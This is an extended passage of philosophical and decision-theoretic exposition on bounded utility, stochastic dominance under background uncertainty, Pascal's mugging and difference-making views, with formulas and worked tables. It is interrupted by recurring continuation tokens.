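Pomatto and colleagues also show that adding further independent noise preserves dominance. An agent therefore doesn't need a complete account of her uncertainty about the universe. If one independent part of that uncertainty is enough to make an option dominant, the rest can't change that, even if its tails are thin.

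But no single background works for every pair of options. That follows from Tarsney's Necessity Theorem:

O stochastically dominates P  ⇒  max Δ(t) > max ∫ Δ⁻(t − b) g(b) db

where each maximum is over all levels t. On the left is the most that O adds to the chance of reaching any level when the background is left out. On the right is the largest loss that O's disadvantage causes, at any level, once the background is included. Suppose someone makes a gamble's prize a million times larger and a million times less likely. Its expected value stays the same and the left side shrinks by a factor of a million, while the right side stays put. If she keeps doing this, the gamble must at some point stop being dominant. In Tarsney's example with a one in two chance of a death, the theorem rules out dominance for any p below about 0.0015, whatever the prize.

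### The threshold for the long shot

The same theorem gives a limit for the running case, in which the safe bet saves s lives and the long shot has probability p of securing a future worth x. At levels up to s, the long shot's chance of success is p and the safe bet's is 1, so Δ⁻ is 1 − p. Between s and x, Δ is p. The long shot can therefore dominate only if

p > (1 − p) × (highest probability that b falls within any interval of length s)

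When s is much smaller than the spread of the background, the last factor is about s times the peak of g. The peak is easy to estimate. The middle half of the distribution spreads a probability of ½ over a width equal to the IQR, so g averages 0.5/IQR there. Its peak is 1.39 times that average for a Laplace distribution and 1.27 times for a Cauchy. So p must be more than about 0.6 or 0.7 times s/IQR before dominance is even possible, and Tarsney adopts the round figure

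p > s / IQR

as the approximate point at which the long shot becomes dominant. If the safe bet saves ten lives and the IQR is a billion, the threshold is around 10⁻⁸.

For a Laplace background the threshold can be worked out exactly. The long shot improves the chance of reaching t if p × Pr(t − x ≤ b < t) is greater than Pr(t − s ≤ b < t). The hardest levels to satisfy are those below the center, where the condition becomes

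p > (1 − e^(−s/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−x/ρ))

If ρ is much larger than x, the right side is close to s/x, the risk-neutral threshold. If x is much larger than ρ, it is close to s/ρ, or 1.39 times s/IQR, which does not depend on the size of the future.

The table applies this to a choice between one sure life and a future of 10¹⁷ lives. The last column gives the threshold for the bounded agent with k = 10¹⁰ who knows that b is exactly the amount in the first column.

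| ρ, or known b | Long shot dominates above | Safe bet dominates below | Bounded agent's threshold, b known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | practically never | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | practically never | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.9995 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.001 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

In the bottom row, expected value determines the choice for everyone who accepts the dominance rule, for practically every p. In the second row, it does so only when p is above 10⁻¹³. Between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹³, a risk-neutral agent still takes the long shot, but dominance gives other agents no reason to do so.

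Tarsney himself thinks neither choice would then be irrational. He proposes that dominance is the only requirement of rational choice under uncertainty, so an option is permissible exactly when no available option dominates it. That is a radical position, but his theorems don't depend on it. Someone who keeps expected utility theory can accept the theorems and use her utility function to decide the cases that dominance leaves open.

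The proposal gives Pascal a partial defense against the mugger. Once his credence in the promise is below the threshold, the mugger can't force him to pay by promising more. A risk-neutral Pascal is safe only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow. But whether the original offer's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is below the threshold depends on how unsure Pascal is about the rest of the universe. Paying would lose him one happy day, or about 1/29,000 of an 80-year life. With a Laplace background whose IQR is a billion lives, the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so he may keep his wallet. With an IQR of a trillion lives, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so he has to hand it over.

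Tarsney expects some readers to find dominance too demanding, since it may require people to act on chances of one in a billion or less. He replies that the case for the dominance rule is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles. If a strange-looking gamble turns out to be dominant, people have a better argument for taking it than they had before. The reply is persuasive if background value belongs in the calculation, which is a separate question from whether the rule is sound.

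### A test for any background

The economists' existence theorem relies on a background designed for the two gambles in question. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a test that applies to whatever background a person has. The test compares one number for the background with one for the gamble.

The background's number is its exponential size, S, defined as

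S = 1 / (largest value of g′/g)

where g′/g is the proportional rate at which the density rises. A large S means that g never rises steeply, and so that very bad totals aren't much less likely than slightly better ones. For a Laplace distribution S is simply ρ. For a normal distribution it is zero.

The gamble's number is its riskiness, R, an index that the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano introduced in 2008. For a gamble X with a positive expected value and some chance of a loss, R is the positive solution of

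E[e^(−X/R)] = 1

An agent whose absolute risk aversion is 1/R at every level of wealth would be indifferent to such a gamble. Riskier gambles have a higher R, because fewer agents with constant absolute risk aversion would accept them. By the theorem, accepting X is dominant whenever R ≤ S.

Many people turn down a bet that wins $11 or loses $10 at even odds. Its riskiness is about $110, so accepting it is dominant for anyone whose other wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156, or a logistic distribution with one of at least $200. The value of $100,000 in an index fund fluctuates daily with a standard deviation of about $1,000, which is more than either threshold.

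A bet fifty times larger requires a spread fifty times larger. In the Laplace case that is $7,785, still only about half the fund's fluctuation over a year. Yet Mu and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, rejected a bet of that size. They conclude that people who reject such bets either violate stochastic dominance or engage in narrow framing, which means judging a gamble apart from the other risks they face. Economists usually treat narrow framing as a mistake when all the money belongs to one person.

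To apply the test to the running case, compare both options with the safe bet. Switching to the long shot loses s with probability 1 − p and gains x − s with probability p. Putting this gamble into the equation for R and rearranging gives

p = (1 − e^(−s/R)) / (1 − e^(−x/R))

which is the exact Laplace threshold with R in place of ρ. If x is much larger than s/p, then R is about s/p. A one in a trillion chance of the 10¹⁷ future, set against one sure life, has a riskiness of about 10¹² lives. The condition R ≤ S then says that p must be at least s/S. So the threshold doesn't depend on the Laplace shape. Any background with an exponential size of 10¹² or more makes that long shot dominant, and a Laplace background is the worst case for a given S.

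### Why uncertainty straightens the utility curve

The argument from stochastic dominance resembles Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a bounded function is nearly linear over small changes. Uncertainty about the background also makes the function nearly linear, whatever its original shape.

Let w be the foreground value and U any increasing utility function with a floor and a ceiling. An agent who doesn't know b has to rank her options by the average of U over all the values b might take:

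V(w) = ∫ U(w + b) g(b) db

V is the utility function that actually governs her choice, and how cautious she is depends on its curvature. Writing v for the total w + b and differentiating with respect to w gives

V′(w) = ∫ U′(v) g(v − w) dv

V″(w) = −∫ U′(v) g′(v − w) dv

By the definition of S, g′ is never more than g/S. Since U′ is never negative, the integral in the second line is at most 1/S times the integral in the first. So V″(w) ≥ −V′(w)/S, and the absolute risk aversion of V is

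−V″(w) / V′(w) ≤ 1/S

This derivation doesn't use the curvature of U. U can have a very low ceiling or bend sharply at some point, and the agent will still be nearly risk-neutral about foreground changes much smaller than S. When b was known, she could be confident of this only if U was nearly straight at that value. Averaging over many possible values of b spreads any sharp bend over a distance of about S.

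This also explains why the test with R and S works. V is nowhere more risk-averse than a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion 1/S. An agent with that constant function accepts the gambles with R ≤ S, so anyone who ranks options by V accepts them too. Since this holds for every increasing U, accepting these gambles stochastically dominates rejecting them. Pomatto and colleagues compare this to a classical result by Arrow and John Pratt, that anyone with a smooth utility function is nearly risk-neutral about sufficiently small gambles. Their own theorem gets the same behavior by enlarging the background instead of shrinking the gamble.

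Only an unusual agent reaches the limit 1/S. Suppose she cares almost exclusively about whether the world's total falls below some terrible level far out in the left tail. With a Laplace background, her absolute risk aversion about foreground value is 1/ρ, the maximum. If she instead mainly wants the total to reach some extremely high level, it is −1/ρ, so she seeks risk. An agent who cares most about totals near the middle of the distribution can be much closer to risk-neutral than either. Dominance has to hold for all three, which is why the first and second columns of thresholds in the table can be so far apart.

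When x is enormous, the bounded agent who knows b takes the long shot if p is above s/(b + k). Uncertainty about b with exponential size S requires her to take it if p is above s/S. The second threshold depends on how uncertain she is about the value elsewhere, not on how much there is. If she were certain that b was 10²⁰, S would be zero and dominance would give her no guidance, although her utility function would be almost linear. If her distribution for b were centered on zero with an S of 10²⁰, Moorhouse and MacAskill's premise would be false, but she would still have to act almost exactly like a risk-neutral agent toward a future of 10¹⁷ lives.

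The figure s/S also doesn't depend on k, the scale of the bound. It is a ceiling on everybody's threshold, and some people's thresholds will be lower, for instance those of agents whose k is already far above S. A known background helps someone with this particular function by raising their effective cap from k to b + k, but it may do nothing for someone with a different function. With an uncertain background, nobody's effective cap is below about S.

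Neither route removes the cap. With an S of 10²⁰, a cautious enough agent can still treat Bostrom's future of 10⁵² lives as worth no more than about 10²⁰ lives. But she can choose to save one life over a chance of that future only if the chance is below about 10⁻²⁰.

### Other decisions as the background

Part of an agent's uncertainty about the world concerns decisions other than the one she is making, both her own and other people's. Tarsney counts this uncertainty as background if those decisions and their outcomes are independent of her present choice. The spread of the combined result of n similar choices grows with √n, so in a long enough series it is much larger than the stakes of any single choice.

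Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* compares a single decision with a series of similar ones. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving everybody and a 50% chance of saving nobody, and the other saves exactly 400. Many people would choose to save the 400, and Zhao thinks that is perfectly reasonable when the choice is considered in isolation. But if officials faced 100 independent outbreaks like this, always choosing the risky response would have about a 97.2% chance of saving more people than always choosing the safe one.

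An old defense of expected value appeals to the long run, and Zhao agrees that the usual version is flawed. Most emergencies happen once, so it isn't clear why an official should care what would happen if they were repeated. The law of large numbers also leaves some chance that the risky policy does worse, however long the series is. A risk-averse person by definition gives bad outcomes extra weight, so telling her that they are improbable may not persuade her.

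So Zhao replaces identical repetitions with the varied series of risky decisions that a person actually faces over a lifetime, or that people face collectively. Zhao claims that if the series is long enough, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that everyone consistently choose the option with the higher expected value. Applying this to a single choice requires a further premise, that each choice should be guided by the series of choices one prefers. To the extent that this is true, one should maximize expected value on each occasion, even if one isn't risk-neutral.

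A cautious official can reject that further premise. She may grant that she would vote for the risky policy but deny that this settles what she should do today, when her choice won't determine anyone else's. Tarsney doesn't need that premise, because his agent compares the options open to her now and takes the rest of the world as given.

The disease example shows why Zhao also has to exempt the most risk-averse agents. Suppose 99 other officials have chosen the risky response and are waiting for their results. If the hundredth chooses the safe one, at least 400 people are certain to survive. If she gambles too, there is a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance that nobody survives, so the risky response doesn't dominate. Someone with constant absolute risk aversion high enough to prefer the sure 400 in one outbreak will prefer it in all 100. The safe response can guarantee a minimum here because a series of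 decisions with limited stakes always has a worst possible result. Under Tarsney's large-tailed background there is no worst result, so the safe bet can't guarantee any minimum total.

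## The view that value we cannot affect should not bear on our choices

On both earlier views, whether someone on Earth should save a life or bet on the long future can depend on what exists in distant galaxies. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since nobody here can help or harm anyone there.

Some who object make utility linear in total value. Others keep the bound but apply it only to the difference people make.

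### How the distant past can reverse a choice

An old objection to average utilitarianism is that whether to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare affects whether a new life raises or lowers the average. Wilkinson argues that bounded utility has the same defect even when value is a simple total.

In the running case, k is ten billion, and an agent can either save one life for certain or create a one in a trillion chance of the future worth 10¹⁷ lives. A gain this large counts as about b + k lives, where b is the value of the rest of the world. If she believes that b is zero, the long shot is worth 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁰, or a hundredth of a life, so she saves the person. Then biologists persuade her that past animals had good lives, worth 10¹³ human lives in total. The long shot is now worth ten lives, so she lets the person die. She switches once b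 passes about 990 billion, although nothing about the person, the future or the probability has changed.

Ancient Egypt alone would rarely change her choice. If it contained a hundred million good lives, they would lower her threshold probability by about 1%, which could reverse only nearly tied choices.

Wilkinson's principle, Background Independence, says that adding the same amount of value to every outcome never changes how two gambles compare. Expected value, which uses a linear utility function, satisfies this principle. The only other continuous increasing utility functions that satisfy it are exponential, and each of those is unbounded in one direction. A utility function bounded both above and below must therefore violate the principle for some gambles.

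Beckstead and Thomas give a harsher example, in which the distant lives exist only if the gamble succeeds. The table lists the number of lives in each case.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

As a plain gamble, C offers many more lives than B at a slightly lower probability. Any timid theory implies that C is sometimes no better than B, even when N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. Now suppose that the n lives in the first column would exist in another galaxy whatever anyone here did. A is then what happens if we do nothing, B creates n lives with the tiny probability q, and C creates a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The totals haven't changed, so the theory still implies that C is no better than B.

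With the running function, this happens when n is 10²³ and N is 10³⁵. B then adds ten times as much expected utility as C, because C's lives arrive only when the other galaxy has already brought the total close to the ceiling. A further background much larger than N would restore the sensible ranking, so Moorhouse and MacAskill have an answer. Tarsney's theorems don't help, because they assume the background is independent of the gamble.

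The same sensitivity can make a bounded agent pay close attention to conspiracy theories. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation faked them. Suppose the world's total is 99k if the records are honest and zero if they are fake, the chance of fakery is one in a thousand, and the utility function is 10,000 times steeper at zero than at 99k. The agent would then prefer an act that helps one person only if the records are fake to an act that gives nine people the same help only if the records are honest.

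### Whether linear utility escapes completely

An agent with linear utility makes none of these choices. The underlying idea, which Russell (2021) calls Separability, is that adding the same distant gamble to both options never changes which is better. But Russell shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that nobody can hold this idea without exceptions.

Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. Gamble W is the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Gambles X and Y have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). W dominates both X and Y, so by Separability, X here and Y in a distant galaxy must be worse than W in both places.

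Russell links the gambles with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice W's number. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the required odds, but together they always create exactly twice W's number. Having W in both places creates the same total if the same flips decide both. The two packages are then identical, yet separability implies that one is better than the other.

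The proof requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes. A version of Separability restricted to finite gambles is consistent with dominance, and Beckstead and Thomas's argument requires only that version. Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the idea that distant lives are irrelevant supports the general version equally well. A believer in expected value can answer that the expected values of two gambles add up when both are finite, and that W's is infinite. Someone arguing for expected value from the irrelevance of distant lives can't use that answer, because it already assumes expected value.

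Linear utility also commits its followers to fanaticism, which Wilkinson accepts. Beckstead and Thomas do not, because they think recklessness has serious problems of its own, including an obsession with infinite payoffs.

### Options that are worse for everyone

Bounding the total can also lead an agent to act against the interests of the people she is trying to help. Kosonen (2022) proves in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that anyone who combines additive value with bounded utility will sometimes prefer an option that is better for nobody and worse for some.

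In an example using the running function, two planets hold ten billion people each, and the universe contains nothing else of value. Without help, all these people will have lives worth zero. Under the joint policy, everyone on both planets gets a good life if a coin lands heads, and nobody does if it lands tails. Under the split policy, people on one planet get good lives if the coin lands heads, and people on the other do if it lands tails. Under both policies, each person has a one in two chance of a good life.

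Many philosophers accept a principle called Anteriority, on which two options are equally good if they give each person the same chances. The bounded agent violates it by preferring the split policy, because its expected utility is ½ and the joint policy's is only ⅓. Some readers may share her preference, since the split policy guarantees that ten billion people will flourish. But she would still prefer the split policy even if it made each good life only slightly more than half as good, which would give everybody on both planets worse prospects.

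A bounded agent can choose against a person's interests even if people are themselves averse to risk. Kosonen compares leaving Alice alone with a coin toss that would raise or lower her welfare by the same amount. Suppose the toss is at least as good for her. An agent that agreed at every level of background value would gain at least as much utility from each equal step in value as from the step before, so its utility would eventually exceed any upper bound. If leaving her alone is at least as good for her, the utility of an agent that agreed at every level would fall below any lower bound. A bounded agent therefore can't agree at every level in either case, so whatever is good for Alice, some amount of welfare among strangers makes the agent choose against her.

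This drawback is most serious for utilitarians. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and overall betterness both follow expected utility theory, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Utilitarians often cite this theorem to defend their view. An agent with bounded utility rejects its conclusion, so she must reject one of its premises. Kosonen adds that ignoring tiny probabilities, another popular response to Pascal's mugging, leads to the same kind of conflict.

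The conflict is much smaller in a vast universe. If the two planets shared their universe with a known background of 10²⁰ lives, the agent would choose the split policy only if it made each good life worse by less than about one part in ten billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill's premise therefore answers this objection to the bounded agent in practice, though not in principle.

### Bounding only the difference

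The other way to keep distant galaxies out of a decision is to apply the utility function to the difference a person makes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference an act makes as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. The paper studies people who are risk-averse about that difference.

Greaves and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this view with Evie, who has $1,000 to give away and believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most good in expectation. But the chance that her money would make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, while a global health charity would very probably do some good with it. Many people in her position choose the health charity and say that they dislike risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explains the choice only if these people dislike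 the risk of achieving nothing themselves. Aversion to risk about how good the world is overall might well favor reducing the risk of extinction.

To bound the difference d, replace total value in the running function with d:

D(d) = d / (d + k)

Because this view leaves out the background value b, the threshold for the long shot is always the one for an empty universe. If k is ten billion, the threshold stays at about 10⁻¹⁰ even if the rest of the universe contains 10²⁰ lives. Uncertainty about b doesn't affect the threshold either.

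This curve would be nearly straight only if the bound were much higher. Curvature removes a share x/(x + k) of the long future's value, so k must be 99 times x to keep the loss to 1%. That is about 10¹⁹ lives for the smaller future and 10⁵⁴ for Bostrom's. Someone who wants a bound because gambling on cosmic stakes seems contrary to common sense is unlikely to set it that high.

She could instead bound the difference that humanity as a whole makes, compared with a universe that never contained humans. Other people's lives then count as background again. If the hundred billion people who have lived so far had good lives, the effective cap rises from 10¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹¹, which is still about a millionth of 10¹⁷.

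Russell describes a related theory that separates value inside a region of space from value outside it. The theory applies a bounded utility function to each and adds the results. Distant lives then never affect a local choice, but the theory is incompatible with value being a simple total. Suppose both functions have the same form as in the running example, with nearby value at k and distant value at 9k. Destroying everything nearby would lower total utility by 0.5, and new distant lives could raise it by at most 0.1, so no number of them could make up for the loss.

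### Choosing a worse prospect for the world

Difference-making views keep background value from affecting our choices, but this has a serious drawback. Suppose the background is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Option P adds 6 either way. Option Q adds 16.1 if the background is 0 and subtracts 3.9 if it is 10. The table gives the total value of the world.

| | Background 0 | Background 10 |
|---|---|---|
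| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| P | 6 | 16 |
| Q | 16.1 | 6.1 |

P gives the world an even chance of 6 or 16, and Q gives it an even chance of 6.1 or 16.1, so Q dominates P. But a difference-maker sees P as a sure gain of 6 and Q as a gamble between a large gain and a loss, and if she is risk-averse enough, she takes P.

How averse she has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose each unit is a billion lives, k is ten billion lives, and losses mirror gains, so that D(d) = d/(|d| + k). P then scores 0.375 and Q scores 0.168, and even an unlimited gain would raise Q's score only to 0.36. With this function, she picks P, the dominated option, whenever k is below about 840 units. If each unit were a single life, k would be ten billion units and she would choose Q.

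Greaves and colleagues published a case with the same structure. If a coin lands heads, the world is worth 10 without the agent's help, and if it lands tails, it is worth 0. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. When x is zero, A and B give the world the same even chance of 10 or 20, so any positive x makes B better for the world. But anyone averse to risk in her own impact prefers A, which is certain to add 10, if x is small enough. Unlike Q, B never leaves the world worse than inaction would, so her preference doesn't depend on a special fear of doing harm.

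Such choices also arise in the running case. Suppose the agent's beliefs about background value follow a Laplace distribution with ρ = 10¹³. Then a one-in-a-trillion chance of the 10¹⁷ future dominates saving one life, but a difference-maker with k = 10¹⁰ still saves the life.

Groups of difference-makers can do badly even when each member gets what she wants. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. Each prefers the safe project if its harm is small enough, so together they save four lives and do the harm twice, when two risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm.

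Rio and Renzo could avoid this by judging the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should be those two instead of all agents, and suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the world as a whole. Treating humanity as one agent would prevent such conflicts among humans who share the same bound. It wouldn't help with P and Q, because the uncertain background there could be the welfare of aliens.

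*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes several repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with inaction. Doing nothing gives 0 or 10, P gives 6 or 16 and Q gives 6.1 or 16.1, so P now adds 6 in each position and Q adds 6.1. The difference-maker then correctly picks Q. But a repair that always respects dominance in total value must also favour the long shot whenever an uncertain background makes it dominant, so background value can again affect the choice, which the view was attractive for preventing. According to the post, most of the repairs also make a comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

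A difference-maker might accept that some of her choices are worse for the world. Greaves and colleagues suggest that she may want a meaningful life, and a sacrifice that changes nothing can seem pointless. They claim that this wish can't be pure benevolence, though they don't call it immoral, and that someone who seeks meaning through benevolence has little reason to prefer an imitation of it. This argument is persuasive against donors who say they want to do the most good. It is much less persuasive against someone who openly cares about her own part in what happens, although she still has to explain what counts as doing nothing.

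### Tarsney's defense of background uncertainty

Tarsney's defense rests on the story of Methuselah, who could no longer count on his 100 years once he learned about the box. He can't influence the box, just as people on Earth can't influence distant creatures. But learning about it removes his reason not to gamble, even though it gives him no new reason to do so.

Someone who wants to guarantee the world a certain amount of value is in the same position. A difference-maker can reply that she wanted a guarantee about her own effect, and that the safe bet still gives her one. Tarsney's story therefore doesn't refute her, since he aims it at people who want to be cautious about the total value.

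One of Wilkinson's objections applies to Tarsney's proposal that dominance is the only requirement of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose all of an agent's background uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, and she is so unsure what happened there that the long shot dominates the safe bet. She also knows that years of research could settle the exact value of those events, and that the long shot would then no longer be better, whatever that value was. Wilkinson thinks it is "deeply irrational" that she can't already make the judgment she knows she would reach after the research.

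This objection does not apply to an agent who maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function. Her verdict under uncertainty is an average of her verdicts at each possible value of b, so if she favored the safe bet at every value, she would favor it overall. She faces the simpler problem about Egypt instead. On Tarsney's view, the research would make the safe bet permissible but not better, so an agent who took the long shot before the research began would have no reason to regret it afterward.

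Russell gives a further reason to distrust the objection. It assumes that if one option isn't better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it isn't better overall. But someone might rank neither a wilderness hike nor a theater show above the other, even if the hike came with a free sticker. Suppose one coin toss gives her the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails, while another gives her the show on heads and the plain hike on tails. The first toss is clearly better, because it offers the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a chance of a sticker. Yet however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer what the first toss gives her to what the second would. Someone who thinks that neither the safe bet nor the long shot is better when b is known should likewise expect that one of them is better overall when b is unknown.

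Wilkinson's own position also violates the assumption. Russell proves that the assumption and dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so nobody can use both to argue for fanaticism.

### What each side must accept

An agent who obeys dominance and ignores the background completely cannot refuse long shots with higher expected value. Suppose she is so uncertain about the background that the long shot dominates at practically every probability above s/x. If she obeys dominance, she must choose it. If her beliefs about the background may not affect her choice, she must also choose it when she knows b exactly, even if b is zero. She is therefore risk-neutral, at least about choices like this one.

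Wilkinson accepts that result and the tiny probabilities that come with it. Difference-makers who want to exclude background value from their choices have to give up dominance in total value, which they can defend only by caring about something besides how good the world is. Tarsney and the bounded agents of the earlier sections let background value matter. This is a smaller concession for them than it looks, because anyone who bounds the utility of the whole world already accepts that the weight of one more life depends on what else the world contains.

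## How the shape of the bound and the chance of an empty universe affect the result

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on bounded utility functions being nearly linear over the range of value humanity can affect. The running example, v/(v + k), becomes closer to linear over that range as background value grows, but some bounded functions never do. Their argument also assumes that background value is large. An agent who thinks the universe might be nearly empty will sometimes make the same choices as if it were nearly empty.

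### Five ways to approach a ceiling

Suppose utility has a ceiling of 1. The best prize imaginable then adds 1 − U(b), which is all the utility left between the background and the ceiling, and one sure life adds about U′(b). The effective cap is the ratio of the two:

cap = [1 − U(b)] / U′(b)

For v/(v + k) this comes to b + k, as before. Now take another simple bounded function, U(v) = 1 − e^(−v/k). A gain of x adds

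U(b + x) − U(b) = e^(−b/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k))

The background appears only in the first factor. With b at 10²⁰ and k at 10¹⁰, that factor is a decimal point followed by more than four billion zeros, but it multiplies every option equally, so it can't change their order. The effective cap is k whether the universe is empty or full. Absolute risk aversion is 1/k everywhere, A(b)x stays at ten million for the long future, and the agent saves one life unless the long shot's probability is above 10⁻¹⁰. If b is independent of her options and no possible total is negative, uncertainty about b only replaces the first factor with its average, which doesn't change the order either.

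The economist John Pratt worked out the general rule in 1964. As yfflood (2024), in *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, summarizes it, a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion is either a straight line or an exponential, and shifting such a function sideways doesn't change the preferences it represents. Adding background value shifts the function sideways, so it doesn't change those preferences.

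Some functions approach the ceiling even faster. One example is utility equal to twice the area under a standard bell curve between 0 and v/k. Its absolute risk aversion is v/k², which rises with the background. With k at 10¹⁰ and b at 10²⁰, the slope of utility falls by a factor of e with each additional life. One sure life then provides 63% of the remaining utility, so the agent would prefer it to a 60% chance of the long future.

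The table gives the effective cap for five functions, all with k = 10¹⁰ and a known background.

| Utility function | A when v is large | Cap at b = 0 | Cap at b = 10¹³ | Cap at b = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v/(v + k) | 2/v | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |
| 1 − e^(1 − √(1 + 2v/k)) | 1/√(2kv) | 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 − e^(−v/k) | 1/k | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| tanh(v/k) | 2/k | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
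| Bell curve | v/k² | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | about 1 |

In an empty universe the five are nearly indistinguishable. In a full one their caps differ by a factor of 10²⁰.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, tries the fourth function, in the form 100 × tanh(x/100), as a way to stop one extreme moral theory from dominating the choices of someone who is unsure which theory is true. Baker objects that the bound can hide very large differences in stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% confidence in a theory on which one option is worth 100,000 units and 51% confidence in a theory on which another option is worth 10,000. Both values are practically at the ceiling after the function is applied, so she picks the second option.

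The running function, with k at 100, gives the same answer. But with a known background of a million units, the two functions rank the options differently. Under the running function, the first option is almost nine times as good as the second, close to the ratio of their expected values. Under Baker's function, the second option is still better, and no amount of background value will change this ranking.

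The second row of the table shows that falling risk aversion isn't enough by itself. In that row, A falls as the background grows, but only with the square root of b. At b = 10²⁰, the long future counts as 1.4 × 10¹⁵ lives, or 1.4% of its size. Reducing the loss to 0.1%, as the running function does, would require a background more than a billion times larger.

A also can't fall too quickly if utility is bounded. If A stayed at or below 1/v from some point on, the slope would shrink no faster than 1/v, and utility would grow at least as fast as a logarithm, which is unbounded. The running function's A of 2/v is only twice that limit. So the function that makes the argument from a vast universe work so well has close to the most favorable long-run shape possible for a bounded function.

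Tarsney and Thomas found a similar division among theories that weight people by how their welfare ranks in the population, with less weight for those who rank higher. A large background population turns such a theory into total utilitarianism if the weights level off above zero, but not if they shrink geometrically toward zero.

### Which shape the reasons for a bound support

Pratt and Arrow both thought that absolute risk aversion normally falls as people get richer. Pratt measured it by the risk premium, the amount of expected wealth a person would give up to avoid a gamble. He proved that if one person has higher absolute risk aversion than another at every level of wealth, she will pay at least as large a premium to avoid any given gamble. So if a person's absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer, her premium for the same gamble shrinks, and a billionaire shouldn't pay much to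 avoid a coin toss for $5,000.

Constant risk aversion looks implausible for money. Mu and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin about a risk-averse person who, at any wealth below $300,000, turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110. If she maximizes expected utility and has less than $290,000, she must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $2,000 or win $12 million.

It is less clear that the pattern carries over to the value of the world. A rich person can afford to lose $5,000 because the rest of her money still pays for everything important, but good lives in another galaxy don't help anyone here. An altruist who cares only about the total might still regard those lives as a cushion, since they ensure that the world as a whole goes well. Someone who bounded her utility to stay cautious about cosmic gambles, however, may not want to become less cautious because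 those lives exist.

The forum thread *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* has a good example of the second attitude. An immortal altruist in ancient Egypt refuses to give up a sure benefit for a small chance of an enormous one in the far future. Thousands of years later, after much good has been done, she feels she should still choose the same way. The commenter wonders whether a bounded function could slope at the right rate to make the Egyptians irrelevant. The exponential function does this, but under v/(v + k) she would become steadily more willing to take such gambles as the good she had done accumulated.

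Some of the usual arguments for a bound constrain its shape more than others. Infinite games such as the St. Petersburg game only require a ceiling, which all five functions have. Pascal's mugger and the gamble on a common-sense eutopia constrain the shape more, because people who dislike those gambles dislike them in the actual universe, whatever it contains. They want a cap that background value won't raise. The exponential function has such a cap, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument fails completely under it.

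But the exponential treats losses very differently from gains. A loss of y lives counts as k(e^(y/k) − 1). With k at 10¹⁰, losing a trillion lives counts as 2.7 × 10⁵³, so the agent would let about 2,700 people die to remove a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of that loss. She would do this even if the universe held 10²⁰ lives and the loss would take only a hundred-millionth of them. A mugger can therefore get almost anything from her with threats, though nothing with promises. Under the running function, with the same background, a loss of a trillion lives counts as barely more than a trillion.

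A recent proposal offers a reason for a bound that has nothing to do with gambling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, holds that variety makes a world better. Each experience lights up a small region in a space of possible kinds of experience, and further experiences of much the same kind add less and less light. Total value has a ceiling because there is only so much space to light. (The ceiling here is on how good a world can be, so value is no longer a simple sum.)

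A crude version of this idea leads to the exponential. Suppose there are M equally common kinds of life and only the first life of each kind adds anything. After n lives, each of a random kind, the expected number of kinds that exist is

M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ] ≈ M × (1 − e^(−n/M))

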